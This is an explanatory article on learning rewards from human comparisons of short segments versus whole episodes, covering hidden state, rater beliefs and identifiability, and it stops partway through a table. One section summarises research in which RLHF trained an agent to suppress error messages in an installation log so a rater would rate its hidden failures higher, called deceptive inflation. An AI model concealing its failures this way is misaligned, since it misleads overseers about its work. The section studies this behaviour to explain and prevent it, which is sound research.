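# Comparing Short Segments or Whole Episodes: Context, Human Labour and Hidden State in Preference Learning

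## How a reward is learned from comparisons of segments or episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the *reward*. Unlike video games, most tasks have no built-in score, and writing one by hand is difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula based on the robot's sensor readings would capture the task.

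Preference learning replaces the formula with comparisons. A person, the *rater*, picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from many such choices to give behaviour scores that predict what the rater will pick. The acting program then trains on those scores. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to tune chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011.

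The designer of such a system has to decide how much behaviour to show in each question. It can be a clip of a second or two, or a whole attempt at the task.

### Agents, states and returns

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is what it acts on. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, such as a camera image, and sends back an *action* $a_t$, such as a motor command. Its *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed so far. An *episode* is one complete run, from the first step to the last. A *segment* is $L$ consecutive steps from an episode. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a two-second clip is a segment of length 20.

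If the agent earns reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the *return* of an episode of $T$ steps is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *partial return* of a segment is the same sum over the segment's steps. Most work omits the discount for short segments.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, r, d_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of the environment's possible states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $d_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this setting the agent sees the state itself, just as a noughts and crosses player can see everything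 relevant on the board.

Real sensors rarely show that much. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a simulated robot had to cross a maze using eight infrared sensors with a range of six centimetres, so its readings were the same at every spot far from a wall. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such cases by adding a set of observations $O$ and a rule $\Phi(o \mid s)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. The *hidden state* is the part of the state that the current observation does not show.

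An agent, or a person watching it, can still work out probabilities for the hidden state from everything that has happened so far. These probabilities are the *belief*, $b_t(s)$. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\frac{\Phi(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''}\Phi(o_{t+1}\mid s'')\sum_{s}P(s''\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)} .$$

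The sum over $s$ predicts which states the action has probably led to. The factor $\Phi$ then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The expected reward of an action is its reward averaged over the belief, $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$.

Suppose the maze robot stands in the open and its sensors detect nothing. Driving forward earns +1 if the exit is ahead and −1 if it is behind. If the walls the robot passed earlier put the probability that the exit is ahead at 0.9, driving forward has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After a different route, the probability might be 0.2 and the expected reward −0.6. The current observation is the same in both cases. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that a reward model that looks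 only at the current observation therefore has to give the action the same score in both. They add that a model that uses beliefs can distinguish the two cases, though how much this helps depends on how accurate the beliefs are.

For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a memoryless reward model, a function of one observation and one action. For Atari games, their model used the last four observations. In a footnote, they suggest a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, for environments where more of the state is hidden.

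### The learning loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and records what it does. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks two segments from the recordings and sends them to the rater as a *preference query*.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, and the first process uses the updated version.

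The rater can prefer one segment, call them equal, or decline to compare them. If the rater declines, the pair is left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about by fitting several reward models to resampled copies of the data and picking the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

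The reward model saves human labour. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score in full, and in these experiments the raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The loop has to keep running because a policy in training starts to behave in ways that no rater has yet judged, and the reward model may be badly wrong about them. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept the agent from exploiting such errors. None of this depends on the length of the clips, and only the second process changes when raters compare whole episodes.

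### From an answer to a reward

To learn from a choice, the system needs a formula that connects choices to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score of a single step and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these scores over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted chance that the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is the logistic function of the difference between the sums:

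$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)} .$$

If the two summed rewards are equal, each option has a one-half chance of being preferred, and a larger gap makes the prediction more certain. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula assumes that raters judge by summed reward, an assumption some researchers dispute.

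Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the *cross-entropy loss* small. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the rater prefers segment 1, the loss for a single query is

$$-\mu\log p-(1-\mu)\log(1-p),$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the rater chose segment 1, 0 if the rater chose segment 2, and one half for a tie.

If a reward model scores the three steps of one segment 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and those of a second segment 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 1.0 and 0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer the first segment with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater does prefer the first, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the rater prefers the second. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the model during training.

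Raters also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. It also keeps every prediction below 0.95, so a single careless click cannot produce a very large loss.

### Credit assignment and identifiability

Suppose the rater picked the second segment in the example. The loss depends on the six step scores only through the two sums, so it pushes all three scores of the second segment up and all three of the first down, with equal strength. The rater's choice doesn't show which step they liked. Inferring this is called *credit assignment*, and the reward model can do it only by combining many comparisons in which the same kind of step appears alongside better and worse steps.

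Longer segments make it harder to tell which steps caused a rater's preference. If a robot wipes a table for 1,000 steps and knocks over a glass at step 400, a rater comparing whole episodes will prefer one without the accident. The loss then lowers the predicted reward for all 1,000 steps, including the 999 that were fine. With a 20-step clip around the accident, it lowers the reward for only those 20. But a clip that starts at step 450 shows competent wiping, and a rater who sees nothing else has no reason to mark it down.

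Kaufmann and colleagues describe the basic trade-off in terms of *granularity*, the size of the unit that a person judges. Judging whole episodes gives the rater more context and covers more behaviour per answer, but it creates a credit assignment problem. Feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from, but people often find it tedious or impractical to give. Segments fall between the two. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats granularity as a spectrum and extends it past the episode to remarks about an agent's behaviour in general. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot that does the laundry might praise the way it folded one item, say that today's folding went better than last week's, or tell it to hang shirts and never fold them.

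Credit assignment affects how many answers are needed to learn a reward, while identifiability concerns whether any number would be enough. A reward is *identifiable* from a type of query if unlimited answers would determine it, apart from differences that do not change which behaviour is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what comparisons can reveal about the reward in a fully observed Markov decision process, for a rater whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

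Comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur, but comparisons of whole episodes determine it only partly. Whole-episode comparisons cannot detect the addition of $\gamma F(s')-F(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $F$ is any function of the state that has the same value at every starting state and is zero at states that end the episode. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except for $-F(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so every return shifts by the same constant and no comparison changes. A segment that stops midway keeps an extra term for the state it stops in, so comparing segments can expose the change. The ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to train an agent in the same environment, because these additions never change which policies are optimal.

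In theory, short segments reveal at least as much as episodes. However, this result requires strong assumptions: that the reward depends on nothing hidden, that the rater scores a segment by its partial return, and that queries include unusual comparisons, such as one step with no steps at all. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both sums equally, so no answer can reveal the constant. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to average zero. The choice of constant matters where episodes can end early, because an agent that earns a little on every step gains by prolonging the episode, while one that loses a little gains by ending it.

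The result also depends on the rater sometimes making mistakes, because how often the rater errs shows how close two segments are in value. If the rater never erred, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the segments, which may not be enough to determine the best policy in an environment that involves chance.

### Where the two formats came from

Researchers compared whole episodes before they compared segments. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues were studying swarms of small robots, for which good simulators did not exist and nobody could say what reward an individual robot should get. They had the robot run a policy from start to finish and an expert rank the run against earlier ones. To learn from a few dozen rankings, they described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical sensor-and-motor readings, and fitted a weight to each reading to score the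 run. In a maze task with runs of 2,000 steps, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly without a learned score. The expert was a program that preferred the run that came nearer to the goal or got there sooner.

In the follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) chose queries more carefully and compared each new run only with the best so far, so each answer gave one bit. On two test problems, about 15 answers were enough to match a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. In one of them, a simulated cancer treatment, the program standing in for the rater judged runs by tumour size and toxicity at the end of twelve months, which a clip from the third month could not have shown. Yet both papers end by doubting the use of whole runs, because the expert may like or dislike only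 a fragment of the run.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used shorter runs in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They objected that the earlier method needed runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each state, and argued that experts would find it easier to judge "trajectory snippets not whole solutions". Their snippets lasted 10 steps, or 300 in a bicycle simulator whose time steps were so short that 300 covered only a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair began in the same state, chosen by the learner, so any difference between them came from the policies and from chance. The rater, again a program, picked the snippet that was closer to what a good policy would have done from that state. It didn't need to see how the episode ended because it already had a good policy to compare against.

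Starting both clips in a chosen state requires a simulator that can be set to any state. Christiano and colleagues worked without one, cutting segments of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and showing them in pairs to paid contractors, who could judge a pair in a few seconds. The two clips therefore usually began in different states. If one clip opens with the robot upright and the other with it already toppling, the rater has to decide whether to judge the situation or how the robot handled it. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this complicates the interpretation of the answers, but their agents still learned most of the tasks from raters who did not know how the algorithm worked.

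## When a short segment hides the state that decides the reward

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots whose reward depended on things like distance, position and velocity, which a viewer can see in a second or two of video. In other tasks, whether an action is good depends on something that happened long before it, which a short clip leaves out.

### The pill and the chart

Take a robot nurse whose episodes last 60 steps, numbered 1 to 60. At step 3 it passes the patient's chart, which shows whether the patient has already had today's pill. One patient in four has. The chart never comes into view again. At step 40 the robot can give the patient a pill or keep it in the tray. Keeping it earns nothing, and neither does anything else in the episode. Giving it earns a reward that depends on the chart, and the designer doesn't know which of two rewards is correct:

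| Reward for giving the pill | Patient has not had one | Patient has had one |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +1 | −3 |
| Reward B | −1 | +3 |

Reward A describes an ordinary medicine with a dangerous double dose. Reward B could describe a drug that helps only people who have already had a first dose. The best policy under A gives the pill only to undosed patients and averages 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 per episode. The best policy under B gives it only to dosed patients and also averages 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A robot that follows A's policy when B is correct averages −0.75, which is worse than never giving a pill.

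A rater who watches only steps 31 to 50 sees the robot give the pill but hasn't seen the chart. Suppose the robot is early in training and gives out pills at random, so its choice doesn't reveal whether the patient has already had one. The rater knows only that one patient in four has. The expected reward is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0 under A, and 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0 under B. A clip without a pill also has a reward of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every comparison, whether A or B is correct.

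A clip that shows the chart but stops before step 40 is no better, because it contains no reward. A segment needs 38 steps, from step 3 to step 40, to show both the chart and the reward. If raters judge a segment by the expected reward within it, even unlimited answers about shorter segments are not enough to distinguish A from B.

Comparing whole episodes easily distinguishes A from B. Under A, the reward is 4 higher for giving the pill to an undosed patient than to a dosed one, so the rater prefers the episode with the undosed patient with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. Under B, that probability is about 0.02.

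A segment needs at least 38 steps to show both the chart and the pill. A 60-step episode contains 23 segments of that length, and only the one that starts at step 3 shows both. With 40-step segments, 3 of the 21 do. A designer who cuts segments at random needs to make them at least 58 steps long to guarantee that each one includes both.

### Which rewards the answers leave open

The same thing can happen in any task with hidden state. Let $v$ be what the rater sees in a segment, and let $b_t(s\mid v)$ be the probability that the rater then gives to hidden state $s$ at step $t$. A rater who judges by expected reward values the segment at

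$$V_r(v)=\sum_t\sum_s b_t(s\mid v)\,r(s,a_t).$$

The answers depend on the reward $r$ only through differences between these values. The formula is linear in the reward, so adding a function $d$ to $r$ changes the value of the segment to $V_r(v)+V_d(v)$. Suppose $V_d(v)=0$ for every segment that a rater might see, meaning that $d$ averages to zero under every belief the segments produce. Then adding $d$ changes no answer, and no amount of data can reveal whether it is there.

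In the pill example, the unknowns are the reward $r_u$ for giving the pill to an undosed patient and the reward $r_d$ for giving it to a dosed one. Short clips reveal only the average $\tfrac34 r_u+\tfrac14 r_d$, which gives one equation in two unknowns. Adding 1 to $r_u$ and subtracting 3 from $r_d$ does not change the average, and neither does any multiple of that change. For example, subtracting 2 from $r_u$ and adding 6 to $r_d$ turns A into B.

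The problem doesn't depend on the average being exactly zero. Suppose the true rewards are +2 and −2. The average is 1, so raters prefer a clip with a pill to one without it 73% of the time, and the data look informative. But rewards of +1 and +1 have the same average, and so do 0 and +4. The best policy is to treat only undosed patients in the first case and everyone in the second, while in the third only the dosed patients benefit. In a fully observed task, the ambiguity that whole-episode comparisons leave never changes the best policy, but this one can reverse it. (Segments can also fail to identify a reward when nothing is hidden, depending on what raters take themselves to be judging.)

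More variation in the rater's beliefs can remove the ambiguity without longer clips. Suppose the robot also works on a ward where half the patients have had the pill, and the rater knows which ward each clip comes from. Clips from that ward give the value of $\tfrac12 r_u+\tfrac12 r_d$, which provides the second equation needed to solve for both unknowns. Giving a pill there is worth −1 under A and +1 under B, so raters prefer it to a clip without a pill 27% of the time under A and 73% under B.

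A clue inside the clip has a similar effect. If the patient yawns at step 35, and dosed patients are twice as likely to yawn, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an earlier dose from 0.25 to 0.4. The pill is then worth −0.6 under A and +0.6 under B.

This works only if the learning system uses the rater's actual beliefs. If it sets the rater's probability of an earlier dose at one half when the rater put it at one quarter, it solves the wrong equations. Beliefs can also shift as the rater comes to trust the robot. Suppose A is correct and the rater thinks the robot reads charts and gives the pill to 90% of undosed patients and 10% of dosed ones. Seeing the robot give a pill then raises the rater's probability that the patient needed one from 0.75 to 0.96, and the expected reward from 0 to 0.86. The rater approves of the clip because they trust the robot, and would approve just as much if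 it had never looked at the chart.

### How long a segment has to be

The belief update from the previous section shows why later steps may not make up for the missing chart. The prediction step doesn't change the probability of a fact that never changes, so only the observation factor $\Phi$ can. For a rater who watches from the start, the chart at step 3 changes the probability of an earlier dose from 1/4 to either 0 or 1. If nothing later in the episode depends on the earlier dose, $\Phi$ is then the same for both kinds of patient and cancels, so the probability stays the same from step 4 on. A rater who starts at step 4 therefore stays at 1/4.

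Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, define a property that measures how far back a viewer has to look. A POMDP is *m-step decodable* if some function $\phi$ recovers the current hidden state exactly from the last $m$ observations and the actions between them:

$$s_t=\phi(o_{t-m+1},a_{t-m+1},\dots,a_{t-1},o_t).$$

This must hold for every history that can occur. Near the start of an episode, $\phi$ uses everything so far. If $m=1$, the current observation is enough. Their motivating example is a robot with a camera. A single image can show where the robot is, but showing how fast it is moving takes at least one earlier image as well. Designers of game-playing agents use the same idea in frame stacking, where they feed in the last few frames together. In the pill example, $m=38$ if we define the state to carry the chart's information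 from step 3, when the chart appears, to step 40, when it stops mattering.

From $m$ we can work out the segment length. In a segment of $L$ steps, only the steps from the $m$-th onwards have enough observations behind them, so the rater can know the state at $L-m+1$ steps. To show $K$ consecutive steps with their states known, a segment needs

$$L\ge K+m-1 .$$

If two images reveal the camera robot's velocity, the state is known for 19 steps of a 20-step clip. If a hidden state took 15 steps to recover, it would be known for only 6 steps of the same clip. For the pill, $K=1$ and $m=38$, which gives the 38 steps found earlier.

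If two segments of length $m$ differ only in their last action, the rater can compare those two actions in a known state. Comparing rewards across different states is harder, because the first $m-1$ steps also count towards the judgement and the rater may have to guess the states in those steps. But the rater has to recover only the part of the state that affects the reward, so it doesn't matter if a clip hides which corridor the nurse came from.

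A long memory also makes learning harder for the agent. Efroni and colleagues proved that some $m$-step decodable problems require on the order of $A^m/\epsilon^2$ samples of experience to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $m=38$, $A^m$ is about 275 billion. The nurse is far from this worst case, because none of the 36 actions between the chart and the pill affects the reward. The samples are the agent's own experience, including rewards, rather than answers from people. For problems with rich observations such as camera images, Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a number of samples that still grows as $A^m$ but does not depend on the number of possible observations.

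### When old information fades

Raters often don't need exact decodability. Suppose the nurse also offers water, which earns a reward if the patient is thirsty. Thirst comes and goes, so how the patient looked thirty steps ago is little help in judging whether they are thirsty now. A rater who starts watching late can soon judge this about as well as one who watched from the start.

Control theorists study this as *filter stability*, where the filter is the belief update applied at every step. In *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, McDonald and Yüksel (2019) compare two observers who see the same observations but start from different beliefs, one of them correct. Their condition for stability uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a probability table overlap. The overlap between two rows is the sum of the smaller entry in each column, and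 the coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two rows. It ranges from 0, when some pair of rows has no overlap, to 1, when all the rows are identical.

Let $\delta(T)$ be the coefficient for the transitions between hidden states and $\delta(Q)$ the one for the observations. McDonald and Yüksel proved that if

$$\alpha=(1-\delta(T))(2-\delta(Q))<1,$$

the expected gap between the two beliefs shrinks at each step to at most $\alpha$ times its previous size. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it starts at no more than 2 and is at most $2\alpha^n$ after $n$ steps. To bring it below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to show

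$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

steps of lead-in before the part that the rater is to judge.

Suppose the patient switches between thirsty and not thirsty with probability 0.3 at each step, and the patient's appearance indicates the true state 80% of the time. Then $\delta(T)=0.3+0.3=0.6$, $\delta(Q)=0.2+0.2=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.4\times1.6=0.64$. After seven steps the expected gap is below 0.09. If all rewards are between −3 and 3, the late rater's estimate of the reward for one action is off by less than 0.27 on average.

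The guarantee requires that the late rater has not ruled out the truth from the start, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. An observation can also drive two beliefs further apart, as in McDonald and Yüksel's example, where a single observation widens the expected gap from 0.30 to 0.37. So changes in the hidden state have to bring the beliefs together faster than observations can separate them.

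Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, used this result to study agents with limited memory. They showed that a policy based on only the last $N$ observations and actions can perform nearly as well as the best policy with full memory, and that under the same condition the gap shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. They assumed that the designer knows the system's probabilities and that the sets of actions and observations are finite. They studied choosing actions rather than rating them, but a rater who sees only a short clip must also form a belief about the hidden state from a limited window.

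None of this helps with the chart, because whether the patient had an earlier dose never changes. The rows of the transition table, (1, 0) and (0, 1), don't overlap, so $\delta(T)=0$ and $\alpha=2-\delta(Q)$, which is never below 1. McDonald and Yüksel point out that beliefs can still converge when the condition fails, if the observations are informative enough. A chart visible over the bed in every frame would inform a late rater at once. But the robot passes the chart only once, so at step 40 or step 4,000, a rater who joined at step 4 still puts the chance of an earlier dose at 1/4.

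Zolnouri and Cayci consider errors in the learning system's beliefs. Their system computes beliefs using an estimated model of the environment, so it introduces a new error at every step, in addition to any error at the start. They need a stricter condition, $\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$, where $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ are the Dobrushin coefficients for transitions and observations, taken at their lowest over all the models under consideration. The expected error in the belief after $t$ steps is then at most

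$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c ,$$

where $c$ is proportional to the errors in the estimated model. However long the episode, this never exceeds $c/(1-\alpha)$. In their four-state example, $\kappa_P=0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.32$, which gives $\alpha=0.88$, so the accumulated error stays below about eight and a half times $c$.

They also derive a three-part bound on the error in the learned reward. The first part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The second comes from the inaccurate beliefs, and the third from a penalty that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two, which together are on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, where $\epsilon_b$ is the average error in the beliefs. Beyond roughly $1/\epsilon_b$ comparisons, ignoring constants, a better model of the environment tightens the bound more than further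 comparisons do.

The assumptions limit what this means for short clips. Zolnouri and Cayci assume finitely many states, a known starting distribution and a reward that is linear in known features. They also assume that raters choose according to the correct beliefs given the full recorded history. Their bounds therefore cover a well-informed rater and a machine with poor information, but a short clip leaves the rater poorly informed. Their main model also gives every transition a positive probability, so no fact can be permanent, and they acknowledge that their condition can be too conservative when hidden states change slowly or almost deterministically.

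### When the rater sees the chart but the reward model forgets it

Even if every rater watches whole episodes, the reward model may not have access to the chart. A memoryless model, like the one Christiano and colleagues used for robots, has to give the pill at step 40 the same score whether or not the patient has already been dosed. Their Atari version, which takes four observations as input, would cover only steps 37 to 40.

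A memoryless model can still score the chart itself at step 3, which lets it fit some of the answers. Suppose A is correct, the robot gives the pill at random in half of all episodes, and raters compare randomly chosen pairs of whole episodes. With unlimited answers, the best-fitting memoryless model scores a chart about 1.3 lower if it shows an earlier dose, and scores giving the pill at about +0.28.

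The robot can't change the chart, so only the +0.28 affects its behaviour. It learns to give everyone a pill, for an average true reward of 0 when 0.75 was possible. If B is correct, the signs flip and the robot learns to give no one a pill, which also averages 0. The raters' answers were enough to work out the right policy, and the loss came entirely from the form of the reward model.

The recurrent reward model that Christiano and colleagues suggest in their footnote could carry the chart's information forward to step 40. The agent would also need memory, because they define its policy as a function of the current observation. But if raters see only steps 31 to 50, their answers are still random guesses, and a recurrent model that reads the whole recording cannot learn from them how the chart matters.

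### When the fact never appears on screen

Suppose instead that the robot looks up the earlier dose in the hospital's database, and the recording shows only what its camera sees. The rater can watch all 60 steps and still put the chance of an earlier dose at 1/4. Each comparison is again equally likely to go either way, and longer segments only take up more of the rater's time.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an agent that sees the full state and a rater who sees complete sequences of observations that may leave things out. The rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to expected return under that belief. In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, and the rater reads the log of the whole session. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages.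 If the log reports that the drivers installed successfully and then stops, either the agent didn't try to install CUDA, or it tried, failed and hid the error.

In the experiments, a visible failure has a reward of −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If a rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability $p$, they value the log at $-6p$, so they prefer it to an error message whenever $p$ is below 5/6. With $p=0.5$, the rater values the silent log at −3 and the error message at −5, and standard RLHF taught the agent to suppress errors.

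Lang and colleagues prove a general version. When the observations are a fixed function of the state, standard RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy whose episodes look best to the rater. If this policy is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks equally good, it must show at least one of two faults compared with an optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real reward to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, an agent overjustifies if it fills the log with details the rater would rather not read, just to prove that an installation worked.

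Perhaps the learning system could avoid this by taking the rater's beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem shows how far that can go. Let $G$ be the true return function, which assigns a return to every possible sequence of states. Let $\mathbf B$ be a matrix with one row for each sequence of observations, containing the probabilities that the rater gives to the possible sequences of states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence. Another return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same answers if and only if

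$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel $\ker\mathbf B$ contains the changes that average to zero under every one of the rater's beliefs, like the +1 and −3 in the pill example. The image $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the changes that some reward function could produce. If zero is the only change that belongs to both, comparisons determine the return up to a constant, which is all that the agent needs.

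In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's answers determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function can fit every answer while giving a very large bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed and a correspondingly lower value to ordinary success. An agent trained on that function would suppress errors, even though the learning system modelled the rater's beliefs exactly right.

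A similar example leaves no ambiguity about the value of a successful installation. The agent installs Python and then either installs or skips NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The log shows a NumPy installation only if it fails, so a log without a NumPy entry can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it. Other logs contain enough information to work out the value of skipping, and the average value for logs without a NumPy entry then gives the value of a success.

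Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four versions of these examples, giving the system the exact beliefs of a simulated rater. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted an ambiguity there. They also proved that, without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

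Finding out what real raters believe is much harder. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that affect the reward. In the nurse example, that would mean asking raters only how likely they think an earlier dose is. They also suggest letting raters question the agent about what they cannot see, but this requires some way to get truthful answers.

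### When the hidden state belongs to the rater

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden states inside the person giving the feedback. Someone reading a long answer from a chatbot may be amused, then frustrated, then confident that the answer is making progress. Their satisfaction with the next sentence depends on this state of mind, which the learning system can't observe because it only receives the text.

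In Kausik and colleagues' model, the environment has an observed state $s_h$ at step $h$, and the rater has an internal state $u_h$ that can depend on everything up to that point. The reward is $r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$. Feedback may arrive only at the last step or at many steps along the way. When the rater compares two episodes, each answer depends on the difference between the episodes' rewards at that step. To prove their results, Kausik and colleagues assume that the history determines the internal state through an unknown function from a known class. The reward is then a function of the whole history, and a system that scores each step in isolation cannot represent it.

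A clip of the nurse hides the patient's earlier dose without changing it, whereas a clip of a long conversation changes the rater's own internal state, because someone who starts at the ninth reply hasn't seen the first eight. The rater can accurately report how the clip struck them and still judge the reply differently than they would have in context.

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show how much the timing of feedback can matter. The lock has $H$ dials with $A$ settings each, and a dial clicks only if it and all the dials before it are correct. Someone who can hear a reliable click at every dial needs at most $HA$ tries, or 40 for four dials with ten settings. Someone who learns only at the end whether the lock has opened may need $A^H$, or 10,000. The contrast remains in their version, where the clicks are sometimes too faint to hear. They prove that with feedback only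 at the end, every algorithm has a *cumulative regret*, the total return it loses while learning, on the order of at least $\sqrt{A^H T}$ over $T$ episodes. For feedback at every step, they prove a guarantee for an existing algorithm, GOLF, in which a complexity measure equal to $A$ replaces $A^H$.

The click at the third dial depends on the first two, so someone who arrives at the third dial and hears nothing can't tell whether that dial or an earlier one is wrong. The advantage comes from frequent feedback by a person who has followed the episode from the beginning, so it isn't an argument for short clips.

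Whether a rater's internal state should count depends on the task. Kausik and colleagues build it into the reward, which makes sense for a chatbot meant to satisfy its reader. For the nurse, the reward should depend on the patient's health, so a rater's boredom by step 40 is a source of error. A longer episode may therefore show the rater the chart but also make their judgement of the pill less reliable.

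## What raters judge when a segment ends before the episode does

Short clips can cut away the future as well as the past, which they cut away in the nurse example. A rater may see everything about the current state, but the clip may stop before the consequences of the agent's actions arrive. The formula Christiano and colleagues used adds up only the rewards inside the clip, so it assumes that raters ignore whatever they expect to happen next.

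Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenge this assumption with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip begins, but it escapes with a scrape. The second clip contains a small penalty and the first contains none, so a rater who adds up rewards prefers the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

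### Three ways to score an unfinished clip

The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the expected return from that state if the agent acts as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The difference, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the *optimal advantage* of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

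For a segment that passes through states $s_0,\dots,s_L$, a rater might use any of these scores:

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t$$

$$\text{segment regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return}=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t+V(s_L)$$

Each score goes into the same logistic formula as before, with a minus sign for regret because lower regret is better. Knox and colleagues proposed segment regret, which adds up how much worse each decision was than the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed bootstrapped return. The $V$ in bootstrapped return has no star because it stands for the return the rater expects after the last step, even if that expectation is wrong.

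If nothing happens by chance, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in the middle then cancel, and regret becomes

$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t+V^*(s_L)\Big).$$

Suppose a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 5 and nothing else has any reward. Two more clips help to separate the formulas: a car that scrapes a wall on a safe road for no reason, and a car that crashes when no driver could have prevented it. For a rater with correct expectations, the scores are:

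| Clip | Partial return | Segment regret | Bootstrapped return |
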